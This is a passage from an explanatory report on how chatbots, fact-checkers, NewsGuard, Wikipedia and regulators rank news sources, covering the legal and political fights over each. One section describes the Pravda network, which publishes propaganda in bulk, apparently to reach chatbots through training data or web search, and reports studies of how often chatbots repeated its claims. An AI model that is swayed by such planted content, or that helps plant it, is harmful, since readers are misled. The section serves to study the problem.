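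In a February 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee advised developers to assess each source before collecting data from it, and to exclude it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The harmful categories include political ones, so a news site could be excluded for publishing accurate reports that officials consider subversive. The committee also recommended balancing foreign sources with domestic ones.

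For news, the Chinese government names acceptable sources more explicitly. A 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which also covers algorithms that generate text, forbids online news services from distributing reports by organisations the state has not approved. The 2021 list of outlets that other sites may republish had 1,358 entries and left out Caixin, a business news organisation known for its investigations. As a credibility ranking, the list reflects official approval at least as much as reliability.

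Officials also test the models. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China was testing models from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance with batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. Anyone can read the rules and the list of outlets, but the test questions and companies' lists of banned words are mostly secret. A Chinese reader who gets no answer about a protest can't easily tell whether the model lacked sources, didn't use them or was set up not to answer.

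AP's comparison is therefore fair in one respect, since both governments want to influence how chatbots handle politics. But the American order works through contracts that a company can decline, and it accepts disclosure in place of some changes. China decides which news organisations count, and a company must comply to serve the public there.

### What a publisher's licence buys

Publishers can influence the ranking by deciding who may use their work. OpenAI has signed licences with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the *Financial Times*, News Corp and the *Guardian*, among others. IPPR presents such deals as one reason why AI tools favour some outlets. When it asked ChatGPT questions about British news, the *Guardian*, which signed in February 2025, was by far the most cited outlet, and the *Financial Times* came fourth.

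The licence probably doesn't explain all of this correlation. The *Guardian* was also Gemini's most-cited outlet, which a contract with OpenAI can't explain. Its articles are free to read, so a search tool can use the full text, whereas *The Times* and the *Telegraph* have paywalls. A licence alone doesn't seem to secure a high rank either, since News Corp's deal with OpenAI covers the *Sun*, which ChatGPT hardly ever cited. A licence may still help an outlet that a model already ranks highly, perhaps by giving the model access to more of its articles.

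Companies' statements don't show whether deals with publishers affect ranking. OpenAI tells website owners that nobody can guarantee top placement in ChatGPT's search results. But in 2024 the trade magazine *Adweek* published details of a presentation in which OpenAI reportedly offered partner publishers "priority placement" in conversations. OpenAI said the material contained mischaracterisations and outdated information. The guidance to website owners and the *Adweek* report could both be accurate, since a system can favour partners without guaranteeing them the top position. To find out, researchers would need to see the contracts, or track how often an outlet is cited before and after a deal and compare it with similar outlets that didn't sign.

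Publishers can also refuse access, but the effect depends on whether AI companies comply. The BBC's block helped keep it out of ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers in IPPR's test. When a block works, a trusted broadcaster disappears from answers, and readers get whatever its competitors have published. Perplexity still cited the BBC often, and the BBC has threatened to sue Perplexity for using its content without permission. A publisher whose block is ignored can't control how its content is used and isn't paid for it.

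Large publishers gain most because they have something to bargain with. News Corp's deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. An AI company has little reason to negotiate separately with a single town's newspaper, and if that newspaper blocks crawlers in protest, hardly anyone will notice. IPPR recommends collective licensing, in which many publishers negotiate together, so that a wider range of them get paid. That wouldn't by itself make chatbots cite the smaller ones.

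### Propaganda published for machines

Some outsiders try to influence chatbots by publishing a great deal. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, so in 2025 researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the real audience might be AI systems. They called the practice "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for "large language model"). In theory, the articles could enter the text that future models learn from, or a chatbot could find them when it searches the web.

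NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread, and found that they repeated the claims in 33% of 450 answers and linked to the network's articles in 56 of the 450, or about 12%.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues got much lower figures later that year, in a study for Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots about subjects of Russian disinformation. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. Most of the references came in answers to narrow questions about topics that reputable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the cause was probably a "data void", a subject on which a search finds few reliable pages, rather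 than successful manipulation of the models.

The two studies differ more on how often chatbots repeated false claims than on how often they cited the network. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted, and some of its questions imitated a person trying to get the chatbot to produce propaganda. The other study therefore probably better reflects what an ordinary user would see. Neither study shows that bulk publishing has changed what models learn in training. Showing this would require comparing models from before and after the articles appeared, with web search turned off.

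The data-void explanation still leaves cause for concern, because a network that publishes millions of articles will appear in many voids, whether or not it planned to reach AI systems. The repetition experiments also suggest that a model may give extra weight to a claim that appears on several pages. If the problem lay mainly in training, developers would have to clean their data. But if it lies mainly in voids, it would help to have reliable reporting in more places and languages, and chatbots that admit when they have found only weak sources. The partisan sites posing as local newspapers benefit from similar gaps in American election coverage. If the river town's newspaper closed, that would create another gap, and the next article about the leak might come from anyone with an interest in it.

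A developer can exclude a network's sites once researchers have identified them, which is one limit on this kind of influence. The same power would let the developer exclude any other group of sites, and their publishers might not find out why.

### Gains, losses and visibility

Some of the gains below are only potential ones, especially those from licences and from the American rules.

| Who acts, and how | Who gains | Who loses | Who can see it happen |
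|---|---|---|---|
| An owner, by editing a chatbot's instructions | The owner, and sources that share its views | Any source or class of sources it marks down | The owner's staff, and the public only if the prompt is published or leaks |
| An owner, by supplying its own encyclopedia | The owner, as both source and ranker | Academic and news publishers that it cites less | Anyone can count the citations, but not see why the system chose them |
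| US officials, through purchasing and consumer law | Viewpoints that those officials consider neutral | Companies whose answers officials dislike, and perhaps the sources behind those answers | The public sees the rules, while officials see the companies' documents |
| China's government, through rules on data and news | State-approved outlets | Independent and foreign critics, and their readers | Anyone can read the rules, but most of the tests and word lists are secret |
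| Publishers, by selling licences | Large publishers, through payment and possibly more citations | Small publishers without deals | Mainly the companies that signed |
| Publishers, by blocking crawlers | Competitors that remain available | The publisher's own visibility, and readers who trust it | Anyone can check for a block, but measuring its effect takes a test |
| Outsiders, by publishing in bulk | States and political groups, mostly on subjects with little other coverage | Readers, and reliable outlets with few pages on the subject | Researchers who trace citations, and readers who open the links |

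## What disputes over fact-checkers and outlet ratings showed

Meta's fact-checkers, the rating firm NewsGuard and Wikipedia's volunteer editors all judged sources for large audiences before chatbots did. All three published their reasons, which AI companies seldom do, but still came under political attack. Their experience helps show whether expert rating can be accurate, fair and widely accepted at the same time.

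### How a fact-check reduced a post's reach

Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016, after complaints that false stories had spread on the site during the US presidential election. Each organisation had to be certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida. The network assesses whether its members are non-partisan and open about their funding and methods.

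Fact-checkers chose posts from a queue that Facebook filled using its software and users' reports, or found posts themselves. They published an article about the post's claim and rated the post, for example as "False", "Partly False" or "Missing Context". Meta decided what happened next. It attached a label linking to the article, and it showed posts rated false to far fewer people. In 2017 Facebook told its partners that a false rating cut a post's later views by about 80%. Pages that repeatedly shared false posts could lose reach for everything they published and lose the right to advertise.

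Software then looked for copies of the same claim. In March 2020 Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts about Covid-19 based on some 4,000 fact-checking articles, or roughly 10,000 posts per article. A mistake in one article could therefore affect thousands of posts by people who had never heard of the organisation that wrote it.

A publisher that disagreed with a rating had to send a correction or an argument to the organisation that had issued it. If the organisation accepted this, it changed the rating and Meta lifted the penalty. The same organisation therefore made the judgment and heard the appeal. Some publishers seem to have had another way to get penalties removed. NBC News reported in August 2020 that Facebook staff had removed penalties from the records of several prominent conservative pages, partly because they feared accusations of bias.

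In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the programme in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, added that bias had affected which claims the fact-checkers chose to check. Neither gave figures on how often the fact-checkers had been wrong. The fact-checkers replied that they had never removed a post and that Meta had designed the penalties. The announcement came two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. Trump had earlier threatened to imprison Zuckerberg. When a reporter asked whether the change was a response to such threats, Trump said it probably was. The US programme stopped that April, and Meta replaced it with Community Notes, which users write and rate.

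Whatever Meta's motives, many Americans did distrust fact-checkers. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. But warning labels can help even people who distrust fact-checkers. Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments with about 14,000 Americans and reported in 2024 that the labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. Still, fact-checkers' power over what people saw on Facebook depended entirely on Meta, which could end it with one announcement.

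### The BMJ's complaint

In November 2021 *The BMJ*, a British medical journal, published an investigation of Ventavia, a contractor that had run three of the 153 sites in Pfizer's main Covid-19 vaccine trial. Brook Jackson, a former regional director at Ventavia, said the company had falsified data, employed poorly trained vaccinators and been slow to follow up side effects. The journal had put the article through legal review and outside peer review.

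About a week later, readers began to have trouble sharing it on Facebook. Some couldn't post it at all. Others saw a warning that it was missing context and could mislead people, and administrators of some Facebook groups received messages calling it partly false. The warning came from an article by Lead Stories, a fact-checking company in Meta's programme. Lead Stories argued that the journal hadn't revealed flaws serious enough to disqualify the trial's results. This was reasonable, because Ventavia's sites had enrolled only about 1,000 of the trial's 44,000 participants, a little over 2%, but *The BMJ* hadn't claimed that the whole trial was invalid.

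The journal asked Lead Stories to withdraw the rating, and Lead Stories refused. The journal also asked Facebook, which referred it back to Lead Stories. In December the journal's outgoing and incoming editors, Fiona Godlee and Kamran Abbasi, published an open letter to Zuckerberg calling the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible". They pointed out that the fact-check identified no factual errors in the investigation, called the journal a "news blog", and had "hoax-alert" in its web address. Lead Stories replied that Facebook had created the "Missing Context" rating for material that is true but could mislead, and had written the warnings readers saw.

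*The BMJ* gained a good deal of publicity from the dispute but little else. Lead Stories stood by its rating, and Facebook declined to overrule it. Each could plausibly blame the other for part of the damage, and the journal had no independent body to take its whole complaint to.

The case also shows how a judgment about one use of an article can penalize its publisher. If opponents of vaccination were exaggerating the investigation, a fact-checker could have rated their posts. Facebook's system instead attached the warning to the journal's own article, wherever people shared it. A "Missing Context" rating is also hard to disprove, since every article leaves something out. If the river town's newspaper reported that the state agency had sampled upstream of the leak, someone could always add that the agency's other samples were sound. A local newspaper would also find it much harder than a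 famous journal to get attention with an open letter.

### How far human raters agree

One bad label is weak evidence about the general quality of expert ratings. A common test of that quality is whether people who rate the same sources separately reach similar results. In 2023, Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that the sets generally correlated highly, although their makers had used different methods. The researchers then estimated missing ratings statistically and combined the six sets into a single score for each of 11,520 sites. Yang and Menczer later compared language models' ratings with a combined human score of this kind.

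Raters agree less about individual claims, especially borderline ones. Chloe Lim compared how PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker rated statements by American politicians, and found that both had checked only about one statement in ten. Their agreement score on those was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two were fairly consistent on plain truths and falsehoods, but less so on half-truths. Sian Lee and colleagues later matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, and found only one conflict after disregarding small differences in rating. That adjustment probably explains much of the contrast between the studies. Two fact-checkers may agree that a statement is misleading but disagree about whether to call it "half true" or "mostly false". On Facebook, such a difference could determine how many people saw a post.

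Ordinary people can also rate outlets well. In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sources, including mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that published invented stories. Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than the other sites. When Pennycook and Rand weighted the two parties equally, the public's average ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

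This is strong evidence that experts aren't simply imposing standards that the public rejects. However, the 60 sources came from very different categories, which makes a high correlation easier to get. If the list had included only mainstream newspapers, the two groups might have agreed much less on how to rank them. The crowd also did much worse when the researchers left out ratings from people who didn't know the source. People tend to distrust sites they haven't heard of, which helps them avoid fake ones but also counts against reliable local newspapers that few people know. Such a crowd would probably treat small outlets no better than a chatbot does.

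### Why a neutral rule can penalise one side more

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues examined the charge of political bias. They followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. By the following summer, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was true whether experts, a politically balanced group of ordinary people, or even only Republicans judged the sites' quality. The researchers found a similar pattern in seven other datasets that together covered 16 countries.

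A simple calculation shows why the number of penalties can't settle the matter. Suppose that each side of politics has 1,000 outlets, of which 200 are unreliable on side A and 50 on side B. A rater catches 80% of the unreliable outlets and wrongly penalises 2% of the reliable ones, whichever side they are on. The number of outlets it penalises on each side is:

Side A: 0.80 × 200 + 0.02 × 800 = 176

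Side B: 0.80 × 50 + 0.02 × 950 = 59

The rater penalises three times as many outlets on side A, although it applies the same standard to both. Now suppose that only 50 outlets on each side are unreliable, but the rater wrongly penalises just over 14% of side A's reliable outlets. The totals are again about 176 and 59, but this time the rater is badly biased. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to compare how often the rater penalises reliable outlets on each side, which requires an independent way of knowing which outlets are reliable.

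Critics argue that the raters may share a bias. Most raters come from journalism or academic research, and in a 2022 survey of US journalists by researchers at Syracuse University, 36% called themselves Democrats and 3.4% Republicans. High correlations between ratings can't rule out a shared bias. If the raters behind all six sets that Lin and colleagues compared had taken ten points off every conservative outlet, their ratings would still have agreed closely. Fact-checkers can also show bias in which claims they choose to check, even if every verdict is correct.

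Mosleh and colleagues answer part of this well by using Republican raters, who had no obvious reason to favour the left. Their approach doesn't address the choice of claims, and it can't show that any particular rating is fair. But it does mean that critics need better evidence than a difference in totals. Likewise, if a chatbot cites fewer conservative outlets than liberal ones, that alone is weak evidence that it treats equally good outlets differently.

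### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard, which the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018, was supposed to avoid many of the complaints people had made about secret algorithms. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes how staff score each site out of 100 on nine published criteria, including whether it repeatedly publishes provably false information, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. NewsGuard asks publishers for comments before it releases a rating, publishes the relevant ones with its reasons, and updates the score if a site changes its practices. It says that more than 2,000 sites have improved in some way after going through this process.

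Outlets on both sides have still objected. Consortium News, a left-leaning site, sued over its low ratings, and a federal court dismissed the case in March 2025, ruling that the ratings were protected opinion. Newsmax, a conservative television and online company, has accused NewsGuard of political bias since 2022. The Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group, calculated in 2021 that left-leaning outlets scored 93 on average and right-leaning ones 66. NewsGuard replies to such charges with counterexamples, such as Fox News scoring higher than the liberal channel MSNBC and the conservative *Washington Examiner* scoring higher than the liberal *Daily Beast*. Neither kind of evidence is decisive, because the averages could reflect real differences in quality and NewsGuard chose its own examples.

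Publishers have income at stake in the dispute because advertisers use the ratings. An average automated advertising campaign runs on about 44,000 websites, far more than anyone could check by hand, so advertisers buy "brand safety" services to keep their ads off sites that might embarrass them.

In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. Trump made Ferguson the agency's chairman in January 2025. On 20 May the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The demand had 31 parts and covered documents going back to the company's founding.

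The FTC then turned to NewsGuard's customers. In June it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic, on condition that the merged company made no agreements to steer advertising according to publishers' political views. Newsmax, the British channel GB News and two conservative groups commented that the condition might not go far enough. Newsmax sent in 14 pages demanding that the order cover NewsGuard, according to *A First Amendment Win*, an article from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. In September the FTC expanded its definition of political viewpoints to include opinions about whether news reports are true and whether a publisher meets "journalistic standards or ethics". Under that definition, a judgment that a site keeps publishing false stories is a political viewpoint.

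NewsGuard gave the FTC 41,183 pages and met with its staff at least ten times. In January 2026 it petitioned the agency to cancel the demand, and on 6 February it sued in federal court for an injunction against the demand and the merger condition. The agency rejected the petition in March, in a ruling that Ferguson wrote. Much like *The BMJ* in its dispute with Lead Stories, NewsGuard had to appeal to whoever had made the decision it was disputing. But NewsGuard could also go to court, where a publisher on Facebook had little chance of success.

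The FTC argues that this was an ordinary antitrust investigation. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson explains that the agency wanted to know whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable publishers. It sent 17 civil investigative demands, some to organisations that don't rate news. Staff had narrowed NewsGuard's demand the day before the company petitioned to quash it, and NewsGuard hadn't claimed that the investigation had changed anything it published. The merger condition doesn't name NewsGuard and applies to any firm that offers similar services. Ferguson treats the earlier public remarks as a law enforcement official's normal statement of priorities.

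NewsGuard argues that the FTC was punishing it for its opinions. It cites Ferguson's remark that the agency's "coercive power" could make online publishers "do what we say". According to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*, NewsGuard's lawyer said at a hearing on the suit that several advertising companies had backed out of contracts and that NewsGuard had stopped publishing some of its reports on domestic misinformation. NewsGuard has also told the agency that it has less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools, which would make it an odd target for an antitrust case.

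Some of NewsGuard's figures for the harm are inconsistent. Its lawyer told the judge that complying with the demand had cost more than 30% of the company's total revenue. In its January petition, the company had put its legal costs at over 28% of its revenue from advertising services alone, which would be a smaller sum. Either would be a heavy burden for the company.

In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding since 2018 to set a common minimum standard for brand safety. According to the FTC, sites that carried "misinformation" fell below this standard and risked losing all advertising from the groups' clients. The three settled immediately, so the allegation did not go to trial. Their settlements resemble the Omnicom condition. According to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*, the groups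 may still consider a publisher's political views if a client tells them to. An advertiser can therefore ask its agency to use NewsGuard's ratings, but the agency can't make them a standard part of its service.

The FTC then withdrew its demand for documents, saying the settlements had resolved the matter. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made things worse by extending the restrictions to more of its potential customers. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused the injunction because NewsGuard hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm without one, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The judge left NewsGuard free to ask again, and it appealed at once. On 6 October a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the kind of harm the company had suffered, as Law360's *DC Circ. Probes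 NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports. No ruling had been reported by early December. Meanwhile the advertising group Havas accepted a similar order, and the FTC says all the "Big Six" agencies are now under such terms.

Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that had reported on advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X, received another of the FTC's demands and sued. In August 2025 a different judge blocked the demand, finding that the FTC had probably issued it in retaliation. The FTC appealed, then settled in May 2026. According to Mondaq's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non Profit Media Matters For America*, the agency withdrew the demand and promised not to issue a similar one.

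The FTC's concern about shared lists is reasonable in principle. If every large agency uses the same list, a publisher marked down on it can't get fairer treatment from a rival agency, just as a newspaper can't escape a low ranking that all the chatbots share. A rule barring competing agencies from agreeing on a common list would address this. But the FTC's orders also limit what one agency may do by itself, and they single out judgments about accuracy and journalistic standards. The campaign group TechFreedom objected to the original Omnicom condition on similar grounds, warning of "chilling legitimate, and protected, editorial judgments" (quoted in MediaPost's *Watchdogs Blast Omnicom-IPG Merger Conditions*).

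Newsmax, which had a low score from NewsGuard, asked the FTC to restrict the market for NewsGuard's scores, and the FTC largely did so. Even if the FTC acted purely on antitrust grounds, this counts against the assumption that those being ranked won't influence public oversight of the rankers. NewsGuard's openness didn't prevent this and may have made it easier, since Newsmax knew its own score and its competitors' scores.

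### Wikipedia's public list of sources

Anyone can help make English Wikipedia's list of sources, unlike NewsGuard's ratings. The list covers several hundred sources that editors have repeatedly argued about, and sorts them into five main categories: generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted. The software shows a warning when an editor tries to cite a deprecated source. Blacklisting, which editors mostly use against spam, blocks all links to the site.

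Downgrading an outlet normally begins on a public noticeboard, where an editor presents examples of its errors or misconduct. For a serious change, editors hold a formal discussion called a request for comment, which usually stays open for about 30 days. An uninvolved editor then reads the arguments and summarizes what the participants agreed. The decision is supposed to depend on the quality of the arguments under Wikipedia's policies, not only on how many people are on each side. The list briefly explains each verdict and links to the discussions behind it.

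In 2017, the *Daily Mail* became the first major newspaper deprecated in this way. Its critics cited a record of inaccuracy and invented stories, and the newspaper called the decision an attempt to stifle the free press. Editors reconsidered the decision the following year and upheld it. Anyone may reopen the discussion, but other editors are likely to close it quickly if nothing has changed.

A verdict on an outlet can also be limited to some subjects. In 2020 Wikipedia editors couldn't agree on whether Fox News was reliable on politics and science. In 2023 they decided that it was generally unreliable on those subjects, but they kept separate entries for its other reporting and its talk shows. Separate entries are more precise than a single score for the whole outlet, and closer to how a good reader would treat the outlet.

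Wikipedia's system seems to keep out most of the sources it is meant to exclude. Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that the share of English Wikipedia's references to deprecated or blacklisted sources had stayed below 1% for years. It is less clear that the choice among the remaining sources is politically neutral. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza analysed English Wikipedia's citations to news outlets and found a moderate but systematic lean towards liberal ones. The lean remained when they took the outlets' factual reliability into account, which a simple comparison of totals does not do. But their measure of reliability also came from human raters, so critics and defenders could still argue about what the result means.

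Politicians and campaigners have targeted the list. Elon Musk told people in December 2024 to stop donating to "Wokepedia". In 2025 Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder, called for Wikipedia to abolish its source blacklists, and Senator Ted Cruz cited the list in a letter accusing the site of left-wing bias. The *Forward* reported in January 2025 that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to identify anonymous editors it accused of antisemitism. That summer two Republican House members asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, for information about editors as part of an inquiry into organised manipulation.

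Openness also creates problems here, because critics can quote the weakest arguments and look for the people who made them. Volunteers choose which discussions to join, so a determined group may outnumber everyone else in a discussion of an obscure source. The river town's newspaper would probably never appear on the list, since editors add a source only after significant discussion. But if it did, its journalists could read why, reply in public and see who answered them.

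### Which lessons carry over to AI systems

Companies that run chatbots should expect accusations of bias even if their systems judge sources well. If one political side has more unreliable outlets, an accurate chatbot will cite that side less. NewsGuard published its criteria and Wikipedia published its whole discussions, but both were still accused of bias. Openness did make the arguments better, because critics and defenders could point to a particular score or decision. When a chatbot leaves a newspaper out, there is usually no such decision to discuss.

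*The BMJ* learned that Facebook had labelled its article because readers saw a warning. People could also read a labelled article and decide that the fact-checker was wrong. A chatbot can leave out a source it distrusts without showing a warning. Readers then have no reason to look for the missing article, and the publisher may notice only a drop in visitors. A record of which sources an AI system considered and rejected might therefore be more useful than a label.

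Complaints about how an AI system treats sources also need a reviewer outside the company that runs it. Lead Stories heard the complaint about its own rating, and Ferguson ruled on the petition about his own agency's demand. An AI company that only promised to review complaints itself would have the same weakness. Even with an independent reviewer, some errors would be harder to correct in a chatbot. Lead Stories could have changed its rating in a few minutes, and Wikipedia's editors can rewrite an entry. But a preference that a model learned in training may have no single entry to rewrite, and an instruction to favour one newspaper could change how the model treats others.

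AI systems are much easier to test than people. A researcher can show a chatbot the same article a thousand times under different names and measure how much the name matters, as Schuster and colleagues and Song and colleagues did with other material. NewsGuard's journalists can't be tested this way because they know which site they are reading. Keeping the content identical avoids part of the argument about bias, since nobody has to agree first on which outlets are reliable. But the test can't show whether a system is right to trust one outlet more than another when their articles differ.

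Chatbots can also judge pages that no human rater will reach. NewsGuard's journalists have rated 38,742 sources in eight years, a tiny part of the web. A chatbot could in principle read the river newspaper's investigation and assess its evidence even if nobody had rated the newspaper. The experiments on names and repetition suggest that current models often rely on reputation instead.

Meta announced its decision in January 2025, so fact-checkers, users and politicians could argue about it the same day. But an AI company could give in to similar pressure in an unannounced update, and outsiders would know only if they had measured the chatbot's behaviour beforehand.

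## Making a ranking open to audit and appeal

If a chatbot stops citing a newspaper after an update, the newspaper can do something about it only if it notices, finds out why and can appeal to someone with the power to change the result. For that, the company that runs the chatbot has to publish its criteria for ranking sources and give notice before changing them. Outsiders have to be able to test whether the system follows those criteria, since it may not. The company also has to give reasons when it acts against a particular source and provide a remedy, preferably through someone outside the company. NewsGuard and Facebook's fact-checkers gave reasons for their ratings, but they also handled the complaints about them.

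No law yet provides all of this for AI answers. Britain and the European Union moved towards it in 2026 by applying rules for search engines.

### Britain's fair ranking requirement

In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, decided that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct in that market. On 17 June 2026 the CMA imposed a fair ranking requirement, which Google must comply with by 17 December. The requirement's legal text is the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*.

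The opening clauses apply the requirement to unpaid results that Google shows to people in the UK, including the pages it selects and presents in AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature. They also cover where Google places ordinary results relative to an overview. This coverage of placement could be one of the more valuable parts of the rule, because publishers in Agarwal and Sen's experiment lost clicks when the overview was at the top of the page.

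Google must then rank by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". It must not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has another contract with it, has opted out of its AI features or has exercised legal rights against it. It must also apply the same criteria to its own services as to other companies' equivalent ones, which it failed to do with its shopping service. A new feature can be exempt from this last rule for up to six months while Google tests where to put it on the page.

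Several businesses asked the CMA to define "objective" by standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA replied in its decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), that the word's plain meaning was clear enough. Its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* give relevance, quality and the user's context as examples. A model that ranks a famous name above better evidence could arguably pass this test, because fame looks like a sign of quality and isn't a forbidden consideration. The clause therefore protects the river town's newspaper from retaliation if it sues Google, but gives it little protection from bad judgement.

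Google must publish enough about its criteria and procedures for publishers to understand how it ranks them and to spot possible discrimination. It must give at least 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers can respond to, such as a new rule against a spam technique, and at least 15 business days' notice of a change that could shift rankings significantly and that Google can explain. The CMA's example of the second kind is BERT, a language model that Google adopted in 2019 to interpret queries.

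The condition that Google "can explain" the change leaves a gap. The CMA's notes leave another, because a notice need only cover effects that Google can reasonably foresee. Suppose a new model cites local newspapers half as often, and none of Google's engineers expected this or knows why. Publishers might get three weeks' notice of the model without being warned that it would cite them less.

The remaining clauses deal with complaints. Publishers can ask Google to reconsider a "manual action", a penalty that a member of its staff applies to a site, and the CMA expects a proper reply within 14 business days. They can also report that an announced change is harming a whole market. If at least 50 publishers do so within 30 business days, Google has to pass the details to the CMA. Sites under one owner count separately, so a chain with 50 local titles could reach the threshold alone. Finally,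 Google must offer a way to settle disputes with publishers that it has manually excluded from its search index. The newspaper's options depend heavily on how it lost its place:

| What happens to the newspaper | What it can do under the British rule |
|---|---|
| Google's staff remove it from the index | Ask for reconsideration, then use the dispute settlement scheme |
| Google's staff demote part of its site | Ask for reconsideration |
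| An announced change harms many publishers | Send feedback, which reaches the CMA if 50 publishers complain |
| A model update leaves it out of AI Overviews, though nobody decided to exclude it | Write to the CMA, but it has no individual appeal |
| Gemini or ChatGPT leaves it out | Nothing, because the rule doesn't cover them |

The CMA left Google's Gemini chatbot out of the rule because it found that very few people use it the way they use search. The owners of the *Daily Mail* and the *Guardian* wanted it included. DMG Media called it "an indistinguishable part" of Google's plan to turn dominance in search into dominance in AI, according to Press Gazette's *Google search AI Overviews AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation*. The rule also excludes advertisements and the separate Google News app. It doesn't cover ChatGPT or other rival chatbots because the CMA has designated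 only Google in search.

Google told the CMA that the requirement would cost more than the regulator assumed, and that nobody had shown its existing complaints process to be inadequate. It also warned that long notice periods would leave users exposed to spam and malware. Publishers and other businesses wanted stronger rules. Some asked for three to six months' notice of major changes, and several wanted an independent appeal when Google failed to resolve a complaint or a publisher suffered serious financial harm.

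Google had proposed the 15-day notice period and a threshold of 50 complaints, and the CMA adopted similar terms for both. The CMA also dropped its plan for an initial independent audit, which publishers had supported and Google had called unnecessary. Instead, Google will submit an implementation plan and report on its own compliance every six months in the first year, then annually if the CMA is satisfied. The CMA can demand documents and commission expert reports if it has doubts, but publishers still can't check for themselves whether Google's AI features follow the published criteria.

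### Control over what Google's AI may use

Two weeks earlier, on 3 June, the CMA had imposed a separate *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), under which Google must let publishers keep material they provide for search out of its generative AI. Publishers can opt out of training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and grounding, in which a model bases its answer on pages it has retrieved. For answers within search, they can choose page by page. Google may not lower a publisher's ordinary ranking for opting out. It must also take reasonable steps to attribute material clearly and accurately, and give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their material in AI search features.

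This requirement covers the use of search material in Gemini, which the fair ranking rule doesn't. Opting out still has the same drawback as the BBC's block on crawlers, since AI answers can then draw on the publisher's competitors instead. The engagement figures may do more for accountability, since a newspaper could see, without running any tests, that its use in AI answers fell after an update. The newspaper would have fewer options if an answer credited its investigation to someone else. Some publishers asked for a dedicated complaints process on attribution, but the CMA wasn't convinced it was needed.

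### When a chatbot counts as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to get this status, which applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its search function averaged about 159 million in the six months to March 2026, as Hajdari reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

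OpenAI has to comply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. It must then assess "systemic risks" every year, and before it introduces any function likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include harm to elections, public debate and fundamental rights, which under the DSA include media freedom and pluralism. OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, with safeguards for trade secrets. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

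ChatGPT is an awkward fit for the DSA's definition of a search engine, which is an intermediary that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results where they can find what they asked for. ChatGPT writes the answer itself, often without searching. The Commission therefore called it a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts partly by searching the web. That makes sense for answers with links, but it is less clear how far the duties extend to answers based on training alone, where a model's bias toward certain sources may be just as strong and is harder to see.

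It is also unclear which changes would require a new risk assessment. OpenAI might regard ChatGPT 5.6's heavier use of searches restricted to named sites as a technical improvement, while a small publisher might consider it a critical change.

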